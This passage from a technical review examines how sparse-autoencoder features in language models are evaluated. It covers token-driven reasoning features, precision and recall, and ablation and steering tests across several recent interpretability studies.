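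They computed d from a feature's highest activation on any token in each text, so a single word can easily produce a high score. A feature that fires on one "wait" in a 500-token text can score as high as one that is active throughout the argument.

To find such cues, they calculated a feature's average activation on each token in the reasoning texts and on recurring pairs and triples of tokens. They then inserted the highest-scoring tokens, pairs and triples into ordinary text. In some versions they put three tokens at the beginning, spread them through the text, or replaced random words with them. In others they inserted two pairs, one triple, or a token with the words that usually came before it.

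Ma and colleagues called a feature token-driven if the largest d between the altered and original texts was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was between 0.5 and 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it was between 0.2 and 0.5. The 45% to 90% of top features that responded to inserted tokens include all three groups. If activations are roughly normal, a random altered text activates the feature more strongly than a random original one 56% of the time when d is 0.2, and 71% of the time when d is 0.8. A weakly token-driven feature could therefore respond mainly to something other than the inserted tokens.

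The insertions could also have missed some cues. Ma and colleagues set a minimum number of occurrences for pairs and triples but don't describe one for single tokens. If they used none, a rare token that appeared once, by chance, where the feature was very active could have been selected instead of a common token that drives the feature.

A language model wrote counterexamples for the remaining features. Texts without reasoning that activate the feature are false positives, which lower precision, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that no longer activate it are false negatives, which lower recall. Because the counterexamples came from a deliberate search for errors, they don't show how common those errors are.

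Anyone who knows that the month feature fires on "you may leave" can write 20 false positives in a minute, and replacing "March" with "the third month of the year" would probably give a false negative. The feature would fail the test even though its precision on ordinary text is 0.90. Few features are likely to pass when someone searches this hard for errors. Running the same search on features for well-understood concepts would show how much worse the reasoning features are.

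Still, the counterexamples are a fair test of the claim that a feature represents reasoning itself, even if they are rare in ordinary text. A feature that stops firing when the words change but the argument stays the same is responding to the words. The claim that a feature is useful for finding reasoning texts in a particular collection is much weaker, and a precision of 0.90 in that collection would support it.

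Ma and colleagues got similar results with two other contrast scores. They suggest treating a high score as a hypothesis and testing it with inserted tokens and paraphrases.

### Whether precision and recall would have caught the errors

Precision alone would not reliably have exposed the tiles in the importance ranking. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tiles fire almost only on the marker at the beginning of a text. If a judge names the concept "the beginning of the text", each tile could have precision and recall close to 1.00. All 62 tiles would look excellent individually, even though they are arbitrary pieces of one signal. Comparing their activations would reveal the duplication, and a second training run would reveal that the pieces are arbitrary.

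In GPT-2, precision would probably have been more useful. On the 1.4% of tokens with the largest activation vectors, about 63 of the 64 active features are partly aligned with v, compared with about three on other tokens. So roughly a quarter of these features' activations fall on the tokens with the largest vectors. If a feature marks some concept on ordinary tokens, its activations on the largest vectors will mostly count as errors. The one-quarter figure is an average across these features, and one or two that are active on nearly every token could account for much of the activity on ordinary tokens. A judge who read only the strongest activations would see little of this mixture, because nearly all of them would be on the tokens with the largest vectors.

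For dominance, precision measured over the whole range of activations should detect impure features like those Zhang and Wang found in their synthetic data. Sharding would appear mainly as low recall. Suppose the 366 tokens on which the "the" feature, the possessives feature, or both fired were all the determiners in the text. Both features would have a precision of 1.00 for "determiners", but recall would be 0.86 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Only their combined recall of 1.00 would show that the dictionary covers the concept. A researcher who instead named the concepts "the" and "possessives" might find high precision and recall for both, and would have to compare the decoder vectors to notice the redundancy.

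The reasoning features could have passed or failed, depending on the choice of texts and the rules for counting spans. Suppose a feature for the word "wait" fires 900 times in a collection of reasoning texts and 100 times in an equally large collection of web pages. If the judge accepts any span inside a reasoning text, the feature's precision for "reasoning" is 0.90. Replacing the web pages with film scripts that contain "wait" 900 times lowers it to 0.50. A check on reasoning texts alone would give 1.00.

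Recall varies as much with what counts as a concept span. If each reasoning text has 20 steps and the feature fires on one of them, its recall is 1.00 when each text is a span, but 0.05 when each step is. The lower figure would show that the feature doesn't follow reasoning in general. It might still mark the steps where a writer reconsiders something, since people often write "wait" there. To test this, the researcher would have to label every such step, including those without the word, and check whether the feature fires on them.

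If it doesn't, the feature may still be pure, with a precision of 1.00 for the word "wait" in every collection of text. The ranking by Cohen's d would then have identified a good feature, and the mistake would be calling it a reasoning feature.

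## Whether pure features also matter to the model's behaviour

A feature for the word "wait" could be perfectly pure and still make no difference to what the language model writes. Precision and recall describe when a feature activates, which depends on its row in the encoder. The feature's effect on the output depends on its decoder vector and all the later layers. Researchers study this effect by changing the activation vector and observing the output.

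### Removing a feature and adding it

Ablation removes a feature, as in the importance rankings, but it can also act on the original activation vector x instead of the SAE's reconstruction:

x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

A researcher can then test a specific prediction instead of measuring the overall loss. For example, they can check whether removing the month feature makes the model less likely to output the names of months.

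Steering adds the feature, usually at every token and whether or not it is active there:

x + αdᵢ

The number α sets the strength of the change. The model writes a text from the altered vectors, and a judge decides whether the text shows the concept, as in FADE's faithfulness measure.

Ablation and steering are largely independent of rankings based on activations, because their results come from computations that play no part in those rankings. However, ablation removes more from a strongly active feature, so comparisons need to be between features with similar activations. Steering also requires someone to name the feature's concept, so a wrong explanation can make an effective feature look useless.

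A pure feature can fail both the steering and ablation tests. Suppose the month feature is active on "March" in "The lease starts on March". The next token is probably a day, so the feature may mainly make numbers more likely. Steering with it could fill a text with numbers, and a judge looking for months would find few, even though the feature's precision for months is 1.00. Ablation could also show no effect if other features encode that a month has just appeared.

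### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each. They used five architectures and six levels of sparsity on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They measured interpretability by how accurately a judge could use each feature's explanation to predict which passages would activate it, as in detection.

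For steering, they drew 100 explained features at random from each SAE and had the language model answer ten instructions at six strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and tested it on the other five. A judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for showing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the steering score was the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

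Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero.

Wang and colleagues then compared every pair of SAEs using Kendall's τ. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. They found a τ of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

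Even this modest figure may overstate how well purity predicts steering. The concepts for the steering test came from the same automatic explanations as the interpretability scores, so a bad explanation would lower both. Among SAEs with similar numbers of active features, Wang and colleagues found an average τ of 0.17, with an interval that included zero. τ was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative among the least sparse. But noise in the scores may hide part of a real association. The comparison uses one average per SAE, so it doesn't test rankings of features within a dictionary.

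Wang and colleagues suspected that many features have too little effect on outputs to steer anything. They therefore measured how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

Cₖ = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

Here p₁ to pₖ are the k highest next-token probabilities. They ranked features by the absolute change in Cₖ and divided them into tiers. For each SAE, they kept the tier that steered best. The table compares the resulting steering scores with those from no selection and from selection by output score, an earlier measure of a feature's effect on outputs.

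| Selection of features | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting by confidence at least doubled the scores. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the means in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Some of the improvement may also be due to luck, because they used steering results to choose the tier.

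After selection, they found a τ of −0.069 and concluded that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. But this figure relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.25 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after, but it gains 100% while the other gains 150%. The result shows that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but it leaves open whether interpretable features steer better once a researcher has removed the ineffective ones.

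### Features for a single word

Features that respond to a single word are easier to test, because a program can check the word without a judge. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, look for such features among the 20 tokens that activate each feature most. Lexical purity is the share of those 20 places that the most common word takes up, counting capitalised and inflected forms as the same word. The gap ratio compares the two largest activations:

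gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

If 13 of the 20 tokens are forms of "March" and the largest activations are 6 and 4, lexical purity is 0.65 and the gap ratio is 0.33. Cho and colleagues require a lexical purity of at least 0.6 and a gap ratio of at least 0.3, and the token must also begin a word. In GPT-2 Small, 364 of about 295,000 features met all three conditions, and 331 of these were in the first layer.

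Lexical purity differs from purity measured as the share of activations that show a concept. A feature equally active on all twelve months would fail the lexical test, although it is pure for the concept of months. A feature for both the month "March" and the "march" of soldiers could score 1.00, because the lexical measure is not case-sensitive. The measure also covers only the top 20.

Cho and colleagues support their selection with three checks. For 64% of the selected features, the explanation on Neuronpedia contained the top token, compared with 8% of the others. This is weak support, because the explanations and the selection both rely on the strongest activations. A failed match is also weak evidence, because a reasonable explanation may not contain the top token. For example, the explanation for one "operatorname" feature, which responds to a command for typesetting mathematics, is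 "mathematical operators and functions".

The geometric check is independent of the selection rule, which used only activations. The decoder vectors of the selected features had an average cosine similarity of 0.103 with one another, compared with 0.022 among the other features. This shows that the selected features have something in common, but not that each responds to a single word. The cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and the embedding of its top token is more informative. It averaged 0.67 for the selected features and 0.39 for the others.

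For the ablation check, Cho and colleagues used a different selection rule, because the original one found almost no features in the Llama Scope SAEs. They chose features whose decoder vectors were close to one token's embedding and much less close to any other's. They then removed each feature where it was active and measured the change in that token's logit, the number the model converts into a probability. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of language model and SAE, the logit fell significantly more than it did for other features with similar activations.

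The outcome of this check doesn't depend on lexical purity, but the features weren't chosen by lexical purity either, so the check can't confirm that features with high lexical purity matter. The new rule may also make the result more likely, since removing a vector that resembles a token is likely to lower that token's logit. Cho and colleagues tested this by comparing the features with others whose decoder vectors were as close as possible to the same token. Removing the selected features still caused a larger drop in eight of nine tests. But good matches were scarce, and in one early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the comparison features lowered the logit by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for the selected ones.

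Most of the effects were also small. In six of the seven combinations, the median drop was below 0.03, which reduces the odds of the token by less than 3%. One reason may be that the test measures whether the same word becomes less likely as the next token. A feature active on "March" that mainly promotes day numbers would show almost no effect on this test.

How much a feature matters also depends on the SAE. Cho and colleagues found features for the token "al", as in "et al.", in two SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Removing the feature lowered the token's logit by 0.38 in one SAE and by 2.72 in the other. Perhaps the first SAE spreads the same information over more features. A researcher could not predict the size of the effect just from knowing that a feature responds only to "al".

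### When the label does not name the effect

Researchers often steer with a feature at a single strength to confirm an explanation they wrote from its top activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) instead proposes a grid of tests that vary the strength and compare steering with one feature, with several features together, and with random directions that change the activation vector by a similar amount.

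One feature of Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top activations came from answers in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model questions about its identity and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. Without steering, 87.5% of answers contained a disclaimer. At a strength of −1,000, this fell to 3.1%, as expected from the label. But adding the feature also reduced disclaimers, to 34.4% at +500 and to zero at +1,000. At +500, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation.

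Much of the steered text was damaged, so the label's failure is less clear than it looks. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 avoided repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. The usual detectors, which look for repeated words and very short answers, detected no damage. A researcher who relied on them would have overestimated how well the model could write in the new voice.

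The result for Gemma-2-2B is cleaner. Subtracting a feature with a similar label reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, while the text remained as varied as before. The drop in disclaimers agrees with the label, but the label gave no reason to expect the rise in "we", so it was incomplete rather than wrong.

The grid also shows that removing features one at a time can miss features that matter only as part of a group. Subtracting any one of three Qwen features at a strength of 500 did not damage recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. Subtracting all three together produced text with the shape of a recipe but meaningless codes in place of some of its content. A strict test found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activation vector about as much. Five other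 sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 answers, although they often damaged the text in other ways. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, at least part of the joint effect came from the larger change to the activation vector.

These cases do not show how often labels fail. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance and found no further coherent switch. However, at the strengths that changed Qwen's style, the text had usually broken down. They also took the labels from their own samples, and a broad collection of text might have revealed the other behaviour.

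### Selection with labelled text

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better steering by choosing features and labels together. They used posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted the tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for the feature-tag pairs with the highest F1, measured over whole posts rather than spans.

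Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is. Suppose a feature predicts "baseball" for 80% of the posts with that tag and 1% of the others. Its F1 is 0.85 if a tenth of all posts have the tag, but 0.57 if a hundredth do. Calibrated F1 removes this difference by reweighting the false positives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + wFP + FN), with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct predictions, false positives and missed posts. π is the actual share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a share the researcher fixes for all tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which gives the baseball feature a score of 0.14 in both cases.

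With such a low value, false positives reduce the score sharply. A second feature that finds only 40% of the baseball posts, but wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other posts, gets a calibrated F1 of 0.53, well above the first. With ordinary F1 and a tenth of posts tagged, the second would have scored 0.57 and the first 0.85. The method thus puts more weight on precision than its name suggests, so it partly measures purity as well as coverage.

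Jørgensen and Hansen then removed tags with fewer than 50 posts, used the output score to remove features with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. They tested these pairs on AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAEs had earlier done worse than simple baselines. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Prompting the model to include the concept still worked better than the features, although the paper's full title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

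Surprisingly, removing the output filter made steering only modestly worse, so most features that matched a tag well already had the expected effect. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. The improvement therefore did not come only from new labels.

Part of the higher score may still come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the forum tags than with Neuronpedia labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on one layer and seven of the forums, but results were similar on another layer they had left out. The method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope. It is also unclear whether the calibration was necessary, since ordinary F1 performed well too once they required 50 posts per tag.

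### How far purity predicts causal use

This evidence could mean that purity is a poor guide to causal use, or that it is a good guide only after excluding features with no effect on outputs. The weak correlation that Wang and colleagues found supports the first interpretation, but their explanations could be wrong and they averaged over whole SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen matched individual features to topics that people had labelled, and the features they chose this way usually steered the model towards those topics. This is better evidence about purity, although it covers only the best matches and mostly broad topics.

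*SAEScientist-Bench* had AI agents choose features for 20 concepts using activations alone, then measured selectivity and steering separately, each on a scale up to 100. The best agent scored 92.91 on selectivity, close to the 98.92 of features that experts had chosen. The best steering score, from a different agent, was 31.47, against 57.75 for the experts' features. High selectivity is therefore not enough for strong steering, even in features that experts chose.

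Agents that found more selective features also tended to find features that steered better. The rank correlation between the ten agents' average selectivity and steering scores is 0.73. Some of this correlation could arise because some agents found the experts' features more often. In the search for a Portuguese feature, one agent chose a feature with perfect selectivity but fairly weak activations, and it steered slightly better than the experts' choice. Another chose a feature that was more active on an English sentence than on its Portuguese translation, and steering with it had no effect.

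Purity seems useful for finding candidate features if the researcher measures it against a correct label, but it cannot replace a causal test. The value of filtering features by their effect on outputs is less certain. This filter at least doubled steering scores for Wang and colleagues, who started from random features. It helped Jørgensen and Hansen only modestly, perhaps because few of their well-matched features were ineffective to begin with. Settling this would require measuring precision and steering for the same features of one dictionary, then checking whether the correlation rises when only features that affect outputs remain.
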